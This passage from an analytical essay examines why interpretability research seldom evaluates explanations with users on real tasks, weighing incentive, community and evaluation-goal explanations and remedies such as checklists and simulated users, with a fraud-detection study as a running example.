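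The counts partly fit this explanation. Studies with experts are much smaller than studies with lay people, and in Kim and colleagues' review, real tasks were most common in healthcare and education, where researchers often work near the intended users. But effort and expense can't explain why a third of the papers Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only examples, because a deletion test would have required little of either. Easy access to the intended users doesn't guarantee a good test either. Experts took part in more than a third of the cancer-imaging studies, but the researchers typically asked them only whether an explanation looked reasonable.

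### Rewards for new methods

Researchers may also avoid user studies because a new method is more likely to be published. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that conferences accept papers for novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, a new method has to beat earlier ones on an accepted benchmark. Interpretability has no such benchmark, so authors can succeed without showing that their method is useful.

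The usual evidence that reviewers prefer new methods is that 77% of the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues coded propose one as their main contribution. That figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show what reviewers prefer. If researchers submitted 1,000 papers, 770 of them proposing a method, and reviewers accepted a quarter of each kind, 77% of the accepted papers would propose a method even though reviewers had no preference. A paper can also propose a method and test it on people. At CVPR, 77% of papers also proposed a method, but user studies seemed to be more common. The CVPR sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that new methods displace user studies.

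Comparing acceptance rates for papers with and without user studies would test this directly, as would surveying reviewers or comparing reviewer guidelines, but neither Orgad and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues present any of these. The closest is a figure from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions were criticised by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Reviewers at a workshop on that subject could be expected to care about it, so the figure is weak evidence about reviewing at the main conferences.

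A workshop at NeurIPS 2023 provides a rough test of the theory. Its organisers said they wanted to give visibility to practical applications, but one of them recalls that few people submitted any (Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*). If hostile reviewers were the only obstacle, a welcoming venue should have attracted many previously rejected application papers. It apparently didn't, which suggests that most of the missing work was never done. Poor rewards could still explain this, because researchers choose projects long before a particular workshop announces its theme, and a workshop paper usually counts for less in a career than a conference paper. The test is rough because Srinivas gives no submission numbers and an application paper needn't include a user study.

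So the theory is plausible but poorly tested. Unlike cost, it explains why authors skip even cheap tests. If reviewers accept three convincing heatmaps, authors have little reason to add an experiment that might make their method look bad.

### Separate research communities

The scarcity is partly due to which venues the surveys covered. Neither Moshkovitz and colleagues nor Nauta and colleagues covered human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. If machine-learning researchers invent the methods and other people test them later, a survey of the inventors' papers won't include those tests.

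The later tests seem to cover only a few methods, which weakens the case for this division of labour. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) write in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers usually choose explanations for a user study because they are popular or because they suit one application. A method that never becomes popular may therefore never be tested with users. Use is also spread across many methods. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people which methods they had used in a recent project, the answers included 40 different ones, and the 24 people who had used feature attribution (scores for each input, as in the bank's lists) named 16 methods between them.

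Tests of real work are also rare across both communities. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* searched conferences of both kinds, and only about a fifth of its 97 papers with user studies measured how well people performed with the AI. The division between the communities may explain much of the low share of user studies at machine-learning conferences, but it explains much less of the shortage of tests on real tasks.

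Useful applications might also be hidden inside companies or in applied fields. Srinivas writes that the team surveyed researchers and practitioners partly to check this. But 24 of the 34 respondents were in academia and only six were in industry, so the survey could not show much about what companies do.

### Not knowing what to test

Researchers will find it hard to test whether an explanation works if they can't say what it is for. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about her paper with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, Jessica Hullman blames the field for never properly establishing what an explanation should do. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree, and their survey is the main data on this point.

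Forty-three people answered questions about a recent project. Nine had used only models that are interpretable by design, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 15 (44%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents could give several answers about how they had checked whether their explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a metric and 4 (12%) had run a user study. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

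With only 34 respondents, the 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 61% for the 44% figure and about 5% to 27% for the 12% figure. The respondents were also not a random sample. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. The 12% may also underestimate how many ran any user study, because the question was about correctness, which a user study can't establish. Someone who had tested whether explanations helped analysts might reasonably have left that box empty.

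The survey shows that uncertainty about evaluation is common, but not that it prevents user studies, because the published results don't show whether the 15 people who didn't know how to check quality were also the ones who skipped user studies. The counts of papers also give the theory little support. Gemini found a formal mathematical definition of explainability in about 11% of papers at the three machine-learning conferences, in none of the 26 at CVPR and in two of the 56 at ACL, yet CVPR and ACL had the higher shares of user studies. A formal definition may be the wrong thing to look for. To plan a test, the bank needs to know that fraud analysts will use the list to decide on transfers, and it can write that down without any mathematics.

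A related theory is that some researchers skip tests because they think their model explains itself. Some of the papers that Suh and colleagues scored 0 argued this. But the nine people who used only interpretable models don't fit the theory well. Three of them reported a user study, a higher share than among the other 34, though none used a metric. Nine people are far too few for a firm comparison. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that these people didn't need to check faithfulness, since such a model is its own explanation. They would still need to check whether the intended users can understand it.

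### The case for computed metrics

There is a good case that much of the shortage of user studies is reasonable, although the theories so far treat it as a failure. Nauta and colleagues collect arguments for evaluating without people, and cost is only one of them. Researchers can use computed metrics to compare many methods under identical conditions, whereas critics complain that user study results are rarely replicable or even comparable. A small change in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. At the pace of the fraud study, testing 100 variants on 500 orders each would take about 640 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work for all three analysts.

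People also tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may penalise a method that accurately reflects a complicated model. Drawing on research on product design, Nauta and colleagues warn that testing too early can lead researchers to drop a good idea because its first version was weak, or to keep a bad one because it happened to please the first users.

An earlier user study at the fraud desk was probably misleading. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested the same three explanation methods with the same three analysts as the later study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, and attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later study, the analysts could not escalate a case, and the measure of accuracy ignored how much money was at stake. Amarasinghe and colleagues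 changed these conditions and added more transactions, and the benefit disappeared. Because they changed several things at once, nobody knows which one mattered. Real experts and real data were not enough to make the first study reliable, and anyone who relied on it alone might have installed a tool that slows analysts down.

Some research also has no user to consult. A scientist who wants to know how a network represents grammar needs to run experiments on the network, and asking lay people about the result would add nothing. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism, and Orgad and colleagues accept that curiosity-driven research can be valuable before anyone knows of a use for it.

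On this view, the share of papers that test explanations on real tasks should be well below 100%. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) recommends a sequence of studies like those in medicine, where many drugs succeed in early trials but fail in a late one, and researchers still publish the results. Most candidate drugs never reach a large trial, and people accept this as normal.

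As in medicine, early tests of explanations are useful only if they predict later success, and somebody has to run the later tests to find out whether they do. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, less correct explanations reduced people's understanding at some levels but not at others, so researchers need to check which gains on a metric matter to people.

The worry about people's preferences applies mainly to studies that ask for opinions, and a test on the real task is a remedy for this bias. The fraud study measured both the analysts' confidence and their decisions, and found that confidence rose with the explanations but decisions did not improve.

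Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer the defence that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since anyone could see whether a new network made fewer mistakes, and that explanation methods have no equivalent. They propose treating each metric as a hypothesis about a particular task. If the bank found that lists with better deletion scores also led its analysts to better decisions, it could use the deletion score to evaluate the next version of the tool and test with analysts only occasionally.

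### Which remedies fit the causes

Checklists are the easiest remedy. The one from Moshkovitz and colleagues includes a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* calls for standard reporting guidelines, because many user studies omit details of the participants, the procedure or the measures. Checklists can help authors who don't know what to test, and better reporting would make the studies easier to count. But neither provides the experts that some tests need, such as fraud analysts. Authors may also treat a checklist as optional. Srinivas says that lacking some of the items doesn't make a paper bad, and that the team's own papers don't necessarily meet them all.

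Giving more credit in review would directly change what researchers are rewarded for. Pičulin and colleagues asked for greater appreciation of high-quality user studies at ICML 2025, and a year later at the same conference Moshkovitz and colleagues asked reviewers to treat problem formulation and evaluation design as contributions in their own right. Trying this would take little effort. The NeurIPS workshop suggests that a single invitation won't be enough, and that researchers would need to expect the credit for several years before they planned such projects. Reviewers might also reward any user study, even one in which 12 colleagues rate ten examples. The added credit should therefore come with the higher methodological standards that Pičulin and colleagues also request.

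Tests on real tasks would take less work if researchers shared the groundwork. Participants in a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, tried to develop experiment designs that other researchers can reuse (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*). One speaker noted that few studies in the field have been replicated. A reusable design saves the work of inventing tasks and questions, but each team would still have to find its own participants. The two fraud studies shared more. The second team reused the merchant's model, the transactions and the analysts, so it could concentrate on fixing the design. A shared platform could give outside researchers the same advantage if a few banks or hospitals agreed to host studies. The drawback is that the results would then come from a handful of workplaces, or even from the same few people.

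A more ambitious approach is to simulate users. Chen and Talwalkar describe SimEvals, a method in which researchers train a program to predict whether an order is fraudulent from everything an analyst would see, including the explanation. If the program does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little useful information. On the fraud data, the SimEvals result agreed with the negative result from testing with analysts.

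Hullman's analysis shows why such a program can't replace people. The bank computes its feature list from the transfer and the model, so a perfectly rational analyst who already has the transfer's details would gain nothing from the list. It can help only an imperfect analyst, by pointing out something they would have missed, and a program may have different blind spots. Nofshin and colleagues try to give their simulated users human limits, such as how much detail they can take in. The simulation correctly predicted which properties of explanations would help real people on three tasks. For instance, faithful explanations helped people check whether a model had used a forbidden feature. But people couldn't answer at all on these tasks without the explanation, whereas fraud analysts can. The simulated users were also less accurate at predicting the decisions of people who weren't top performers.

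Simulation therefore seems most useful for narrowing the options before a real study, as both teams recommend. If reviewers started to accept simulation instead of a real study, tests on real tasks could become even rarer. Gemini found simulated user studies in about 4% of the papers from the three machine-learning conferences and in 8 of the 56 from ACL.

Hullman also recommends two calculations before anyone recruits participants. The first compares an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of each case with one who knows only the overall rates. If the best blanket policy for the bank's doubtful transfers loses 10,000 euros a week and the best possible use of the details loses 9,800, no feature list can save more than 200 euros a week, and a study would waste the analysts' time. The second estimates how much the details could add to the decisions that analysts already make. A low value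 on either is a reason to pick another task, though high values on both don't guarantee that a list will help. These calculations would also make negative results easier to interpret. In the fraud study, even the model's score did not significantly reduce the revenue lost, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model relies on the same signals as the analysts. There may have been little room for any explanation to improve the decisions.

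Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by the actions it makes possible. They ask how precisely a paper describes an action and how well its authors have tested it, preferably against ordinary alternatives such as retraining the model. This standard suits research on model internals better than a requirement for user studies. If the bank's developers discover that their model relies on branch codes, they can repair it and measure the result without recruiting anyone. When a user takes the action, such as an analyst who must approve or block a transfer, Orgad and colleagues say the test will typically need human participants. The standard would have to include strict evidence requirements, though, since by Gemini's count 76% of papers already claim some practical benefit.
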